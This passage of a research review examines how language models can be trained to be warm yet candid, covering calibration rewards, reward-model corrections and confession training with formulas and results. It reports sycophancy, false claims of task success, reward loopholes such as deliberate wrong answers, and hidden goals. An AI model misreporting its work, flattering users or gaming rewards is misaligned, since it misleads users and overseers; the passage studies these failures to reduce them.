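A company could run the missing test with little new work. OpenAI already tests many adjustments separately before combining them. If the April update had consisted only of the changes to feedback, memory and data, there would be eight possible versions: the original, three with one change, three with two changes and one with all three. OpenAI's normal process would produce all of these except the three with two changes. Those three matter because OpenAI suspects the changes caused harm in combination.

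To test warmth, one of the changes would have to affect tone alone. The company would then publish, for every version:

- how warm people judged the replies to be
- the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers to the same questions
- the confidence the model stated in each answer
- how often it contradicted its own neutral answers under pressure
- how often its reports of finished work matched the work

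It would also need to state the weight of each reward, keep the system prompt and memory settings the same, and repeat the training to show how much the results vary by chance. None of this requires releasing the model or its data. A company worried about trade secrets could let an outside evaluator test the versions privately, which would also address the suspicion that it had published only favorable comparisons.

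## Can a model be trained to be both warm and candid?

A model can probably be trained to be both warm and candid, but nobody has fully shown it yet. Several training methods make models state their confidence more accurately, often while giving nearly as many right answers, and none of these methods requires a cold tone. But researchers have rarely tested them on models trained for warmth.

Suppose a user is planning to surprise their mother with a trip to a small museum and asks whether it opens on Mondays. The model's best answer is yes, and it answers questions like this correctly 60% of the time. The replies below show that a reply's tone and the doubt it expresses can vary independently.

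| Style | Reply |
|---|---|
| Warm and overconfident | "What a lovely idea! It's open on Mondays, so the two of you are all set." |
| Cold and calibrated | "Probably open on Mondays. Confidence: 60%. Check the website." |
| Warm and calibrated | "What a lovely idea! I think it's open on Mondays, but I'm only about 60% sure, so please check the website before you set off." |

### Correcting the reward model

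Reward models tend to favour high confidence scores, and Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to stop an assistant from learning this bias during PPO. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model:

1. Take pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and add an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10.
2. Make two copies of each reply, one with a random high score and one with a random low score.
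3. Fine-tune the reward model to favour the high score on the preferred reply and the low score on the rejected one.
4. Run PPO as usual with the corrected reward model.

The other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward. A program removes the confidence score from the reply, and the reward model rates what is left. If this rating is *r̂*, the running average of recent ratings is *r̄*, and the stated confidence is *s* on a scale from 0 to 1, the assistant receives:

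$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

A reply rated 1 point above average gains 0.8 points if the model stated 90% confidence and loses 0.6 if it stated 20%. The adjustments reverse for a reply rated 1 point below average, which loses 0.8 points at 90% confidence and gains 0.6 at 20%.

PPO-M and PPO-C both reduced the expected calibration error of Llama 3 8B on professional knowledge questions. The error was 0.495 after PPO with the original reward model and requests for confidence, 0.385 after PPO-M and 0.332 after PPO-C. Accuracy was 50.1% after PPO with requests for confidence, 50.2% after PPO-M and 48.0% after PPO-C. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of 10, PPO-M got 8.05 and PPO-C got 7.87, compared with 8.00 for ordinary PPO.

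PPO-M and PPO-C made the models less confident overall, but the confidence scores still didn't help to identify wrong answers. On the same knowledge questions, a right answer had a 49% chance of getting a higher score than a wrong one after PPO-M and a 53% chance after PPO-C, about the same as guessing.

PPO-C's formula helps to explain this. The adjustment is linear in stated confidence, so the model gets the most reward by stating 100% when the expected rating is above average and 0% otherwise, and never has a reason to state 60%. Both methods also use the reward model's ratings in place of the truth. They therefore need no answer key, but a comforting falsehood that the reward model rates highly would get more reward if the assistant sounded sure of it.

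Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. They gave each reward model the same answers with and without a hedge, and recorded the internal activations that it turns into a score. Subtracting the average for plain answers from the average for hedged ones gave a direction *p*, scaled to length 1, that tracks hedging. For each new reply with activations *h*, they removed the part that lies along this direction before the model computed its score:

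$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Setting *α* = 1 removes the direction completely. The correction reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models. They now scored the plain answer higher on questions where they could identify the correct answer, and the hedged answer higher where they couldn't. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

Removing too much can destroy useful information. In a second test, the team labelled each right answer with low, medium or high confidence. They then removed the directions for these labels and checked whether each reward model favoured higher confidence on questions it could answer. For Skywork Qwen 8B, the correlation between favouring higher confidence and being able to answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at a removal strength of *α* = 1, but fell to 0.01 at *α* = 1.5. For Skywork Llama 8B, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35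 to 0.13, so developers would need to tune the strength for each model.

The technique did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not lower the reward for agreeing with a user's mistakes without side effects, such as also lowering the reward for agreeing when the user was right. This gap is serious for warm assistants because they made the most errors when users stated false beliefs. The team did not train an assistant with the corrected reward models, so it is unknown how much more candid one would become.

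### Capping the DPO margin

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so any fix has to change the training loss. Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. Once a pair of answers reaches the ceiling, it stops pushing the model any further. The ceiling depends on how uncertain the starting model was:

$$M_{\max}=3.8\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{H}{\ln V}\right)$$

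*H* is the entropy of the starting model's predictions and *V* is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The ceiling is 3.8 when the starting model gave all the probability to one token, and falls to about 1.4 when it gave every token equal probability. Training can therefore change the model less on questions where its starting predictions were very uncertain.

The team reports that the cap cut errors made at 95% confidence or more by up to 35.3%. That figure comes from Mistral 7B after eight passes through the data, when ordinary DPO produced 2,409 such errors and the capped version produced 1,559. After one pass, the cap cut these errors by only 2.4%, from 1,630 to 1,591. The largest cut in any single-pass test was 10.8%, from 102 errors to 91, and the cap made almost no difference in Qwen3 8B.

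Stopping early would have worked nearly as well as the cap for Mistral, since one pass of ordinary DPO produced only 71 more confident errors than eight passes with the cap. The cap is mainly a safeguard against training for too long. It did not visibly reduce accuracy, but the capped model was still overconfident.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A more direct approach is to make the reward depend on whether the stated confidence was right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The outcome *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual point for correctness:

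$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is:

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]-(1-p)\,q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so any other figure lowers the reward. The table shows this for an answer that is right 60% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
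|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.24 |

Because of the first term, *p*², the model also does best by giving the answer it considers most likely. Without the point for correctness, an answer with an honest confidence of 60% would score −0.24 on average, so the model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score zero. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods with no reward for correctness allowed this.

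A logarithmic penalty for miscalibration would leave the loophole open, because the honest 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, which is still less than the deliberate error earns. The Brier penalty closes the loophole because it can never exceed 1 point.

The team trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

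| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

These scores helped separate right answers from wrong ones, unlike those from PPO-M and PPO-C. On HotpotQA, a right answer had a 69% chance of getting a higher score than a wrong one, compared with 50% after training for correctness alone.

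The method can make responses longer and less accurate. Responses averaged 249 tokens instead of 92 because the model reasoned about its uncertainty before giving a score. Without that reasoning, responses averaged 113 tokens and the ECE was 0.09, still far below 0.37. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the team first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of such reasoning. This version was the best calibrated on unfamiliar subjects, but its accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after training for correctness alone.

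The calibration reward itself can also reduce accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) retested RLCR on three models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. They compared RLCR with their own method, which also asks the model to score its confidence in its reasoning. Under their method, the model loses reward for any gap between the two confidence scores if its answer is right, and if the answer is wrong, it loses more reward the more confident it was in its reasoning.

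| Training of the Llama model on mathematics | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | Other subjects: accuracy | Other subjects: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RLCR lowered this model's accuracy on mathematics by 7.4 points, but lowered the accuracy of the two Qwen models in the study by only 2.0 and 0.6. According to the formula, accuracy should not fall, but the formula describes the answers that earn the most reward, and training may not produce those answers.

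RL-ARC's error may be lower partly because it trains models to understate their confidence. Its extra penalties shrink when both scores are low, so a model gets the most reward by stating slightly less than its true chance of being right. For example, if both penalties had a weight of 0.5, the best figure to state for an answer that is right 60% of the time would be about 54%. The results on other subjects fit this explanation. The ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.19, but the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one was 64% with both methods.

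### Training a model to admit faults

A model has to report on its work afterward to let users know that it skipped a step or failed at a task, since a calibrated score doesn't show this. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer and rewarded the confession's honesty regardless of how well the model had done the task. If admitting a mistake lowered the reward, training would encourage the model to hide it.

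The paper also describes self-report fine-tuning, in which researchers trained models to admit errors on simple factual questions. The models then became more willing to admit to hidden goals in tests. Split personality training itself puts the honest reporting in an add-on that stays off while the main model writes its answer. This design could suit a warm assistant, since training the add-on can't change the assistant's manner, though it can't make the assistant's own replies more candid either.

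If training doesn't reward a model for admitting faults, whether it admits them may depend largely on luck. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), Feng, Goodman and colleagues gave small models puzzles that required combining four numbers to reach a target. The models had already learned to report failed attempts. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only solved puzzles, and repeated this training 20 times with different random choices.

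The share of puzzles solved varied from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures the model admitted varied from 26% to 90%. In one test, the team restored a half-trained model ten times and changed only the randomness in its later attempts. The ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

The instability also affected friendly wording. When some training examples included "Thanks for the question" with no rule for when to use it, the trained models used it between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt showed when to use the phrase, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Developers who want candour therefore have to specify when the model should be candid. Because runs vary this much, a difference between one warm model and one neutral model could be due to chance rather than warmth.

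Feng and colleagues found that a direct reward could increase or restore admissions only while the model still produced some to reward. They also penalised the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this penalty cut false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures and silent endings from 21% to 2%. The model also solved 6.9 percentage points more of the puzzles, though smaller models solved fewer with the penalty than without it.

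These experiments used puzzles whose solutions a program can check, and some models from other families did not show such large swings. The experiments don't establish how often a commercial assistant's candour changes between training runs.

### From a number to candid wording

Some methods are applied after training. Sahoo used 200 multiple-choice questions to fit a correction to Qwen3 8B's probabilities, which cut the model's expected calibration error on other questions by 40% to 64%. This helps software that reads the probabilities, but the user still sees the same text.

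Training with calibration rewards leaves a similar gap. RLCR scores only the number in the confidence field, so a model could put 0.60 there and still write "It's open on Mondays!" in its reply. If a developer hides the field, users would see only the overconfident reply, even though the model's confidence scores are well calibrated.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train a model's confidence scores separately from its wording. In the first stage, the model writes a confidence score after every sentence. The main reward depends on how closely each score matches how often the model makes the same statement when it answers repeatedly.

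The model also predicts what share of its scores will match. If it predicts 50% and the true share is 80%, its self-assessment gets 1 − (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.91. Among answers whose scores match better than average, training gives more weight to those with better self-assessments. Liu and colleagues report that this improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning while preserving accuracy.

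In the second stage, another language model rewrites the reply, choosing hedges that suit each score and the user's preferred style. A developer could ask for a warm style at this stage without retraining the first model. Human raters compared the wording with the strongest alternative's on naturalness, variety, helpfulness and fit with the context, and preferred it in 96% of comparisons on average.

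Those ratings don't show whether readers would correctly judge how likely each statement is to be true. Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy when a model repeats the same mistake, as Huang and colleagues' models usually did when they were confidently wrong. A model whose stated confidence matched its consistency would still sound sure of those errors. Liu and colleagues include smaller rewards for correctness and for matching confidence to accuracy, which should limit this problem.

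Hedges are also less precise than numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that fine-tuning made hedged wording more reliable, but noted that people interpret the same hedge very differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore gives each hedge a range of probabilities. It places a phrase in 20 sentences and collects up to 180 confidence ratings of those sentences from automatic evaluators.

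Warmth could make hedges harder to interpret. People often say "I think" to be polite, even when they have little doubt, so the phrase may not signal doubt when a friendly model uses it. The warm reply about the museum avoids this ambiguity by giving a number and suggesting a check.

### Long conversations and upset users

Most of this evidence comes from single questions. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) points out that models easily change their position when a user disagrees, and that researchers have barely studied whether confidence stays calibrated over the course of a conversation.

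In the museum example, the user might reply, "Are you sure? I've already told my mum, and I'm so stressed about this." That message contains no evidence about opening hours, so the model should offer reassurance and keep its estimate at 60%. If the user says the museum's phone message gives Monday hours, the estimate should rise. A useful test would be to send both kinds of message over ten or more turns and compare the change in the model's confidence after each message with the evidence that message contains.

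Shi and colleagues used emotional questions to measure accuracy, not confidence. Their separate sycophancy test suggests that prompts alone won't stop a model from yielding to users' opinions. Even with the best of their eight system prompts, GPT-4o mini sided with the user's opinion 89% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 77%.

### When a model hedges everything

Asking a model to be careful can remove far more right answers than confident errors. Huang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to express uncertainty and tested it on 4,422 questions. Its confident errors fell from 324 to 306, a cut of 5.6%, but it kept only 65.2% of its right answers. If it had originally got about half the questions right, it would have lost roughly 770 right answers while making 18 fewer confident errors.

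Asking the model to review its answers did not work much better, removing 4.9% of the confident errors and keeping 81.4% of the right answers. Llama 3.1 8B kept 1.9% of its right answers after the same request.

A calibration reward discourages blanket hedging as well as overconfidence. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Under RLCR, it earns 0.45 points on average if it states those figures but only 0.36 if it states 60% every time, even though its expected calibration error would be zero in both cases. But the reward does not prevent blanket hedging if a step that rewrites answers in a friendlier tone adds "I could be wrong" to every sentence.

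### Which methods have researchers tested with warmth?

Shi and colleagues tested warmth alongside accuracy and belief honesty, using prompts and training that adapted the tone to the task. One prompt asked for warmth in response to emotional content and directness about facts. With this prompt, GPT-4o mini scored within 1.1 points of its minimal-prompt result on school mathematics, and it scored higher on trivia than with any of the other seven prompts. A prompt that asked for warmth everywhere cut the trivia score from 73% to 62%. The team did not measure calibration.

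None of the other methods has a reported test on a model trained for warmth. PPO-M, PPO-C, the DPO cap and calibration rewards were tested for calibration, and Feng and colleagues measured whether models admitted failure. Liu and colleagues come closest to a combined method because their rewriting step can follow a requested style, but that step changes the style of the final text and doesn't train the model to be warm.

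Combining the rewards could create a new problem. Suppose a developer adds a warmth score to RLCR's reward. If the score depends only on friendliness, the model still does best by stating its true chance of being right. But a judge that finds confident replies friendlier might give an extra 0.2 points at full confidence, and proportionally less below that. The part of the average reward that depends on *q* is then:

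$$-(q-p)^2+0.2\,q$$

This is highest when *q* = *p* + 0.1, so the model would learn to state 70% for an answer that is right 60% of the time. Before training, the developer could test whether the judge favors confidence by giving it pairs of equally friendly replies that differ only in stated confidence. If the judge scores the more confident reply higher, the developer could try removing that preference with Fein and colleagues' method.
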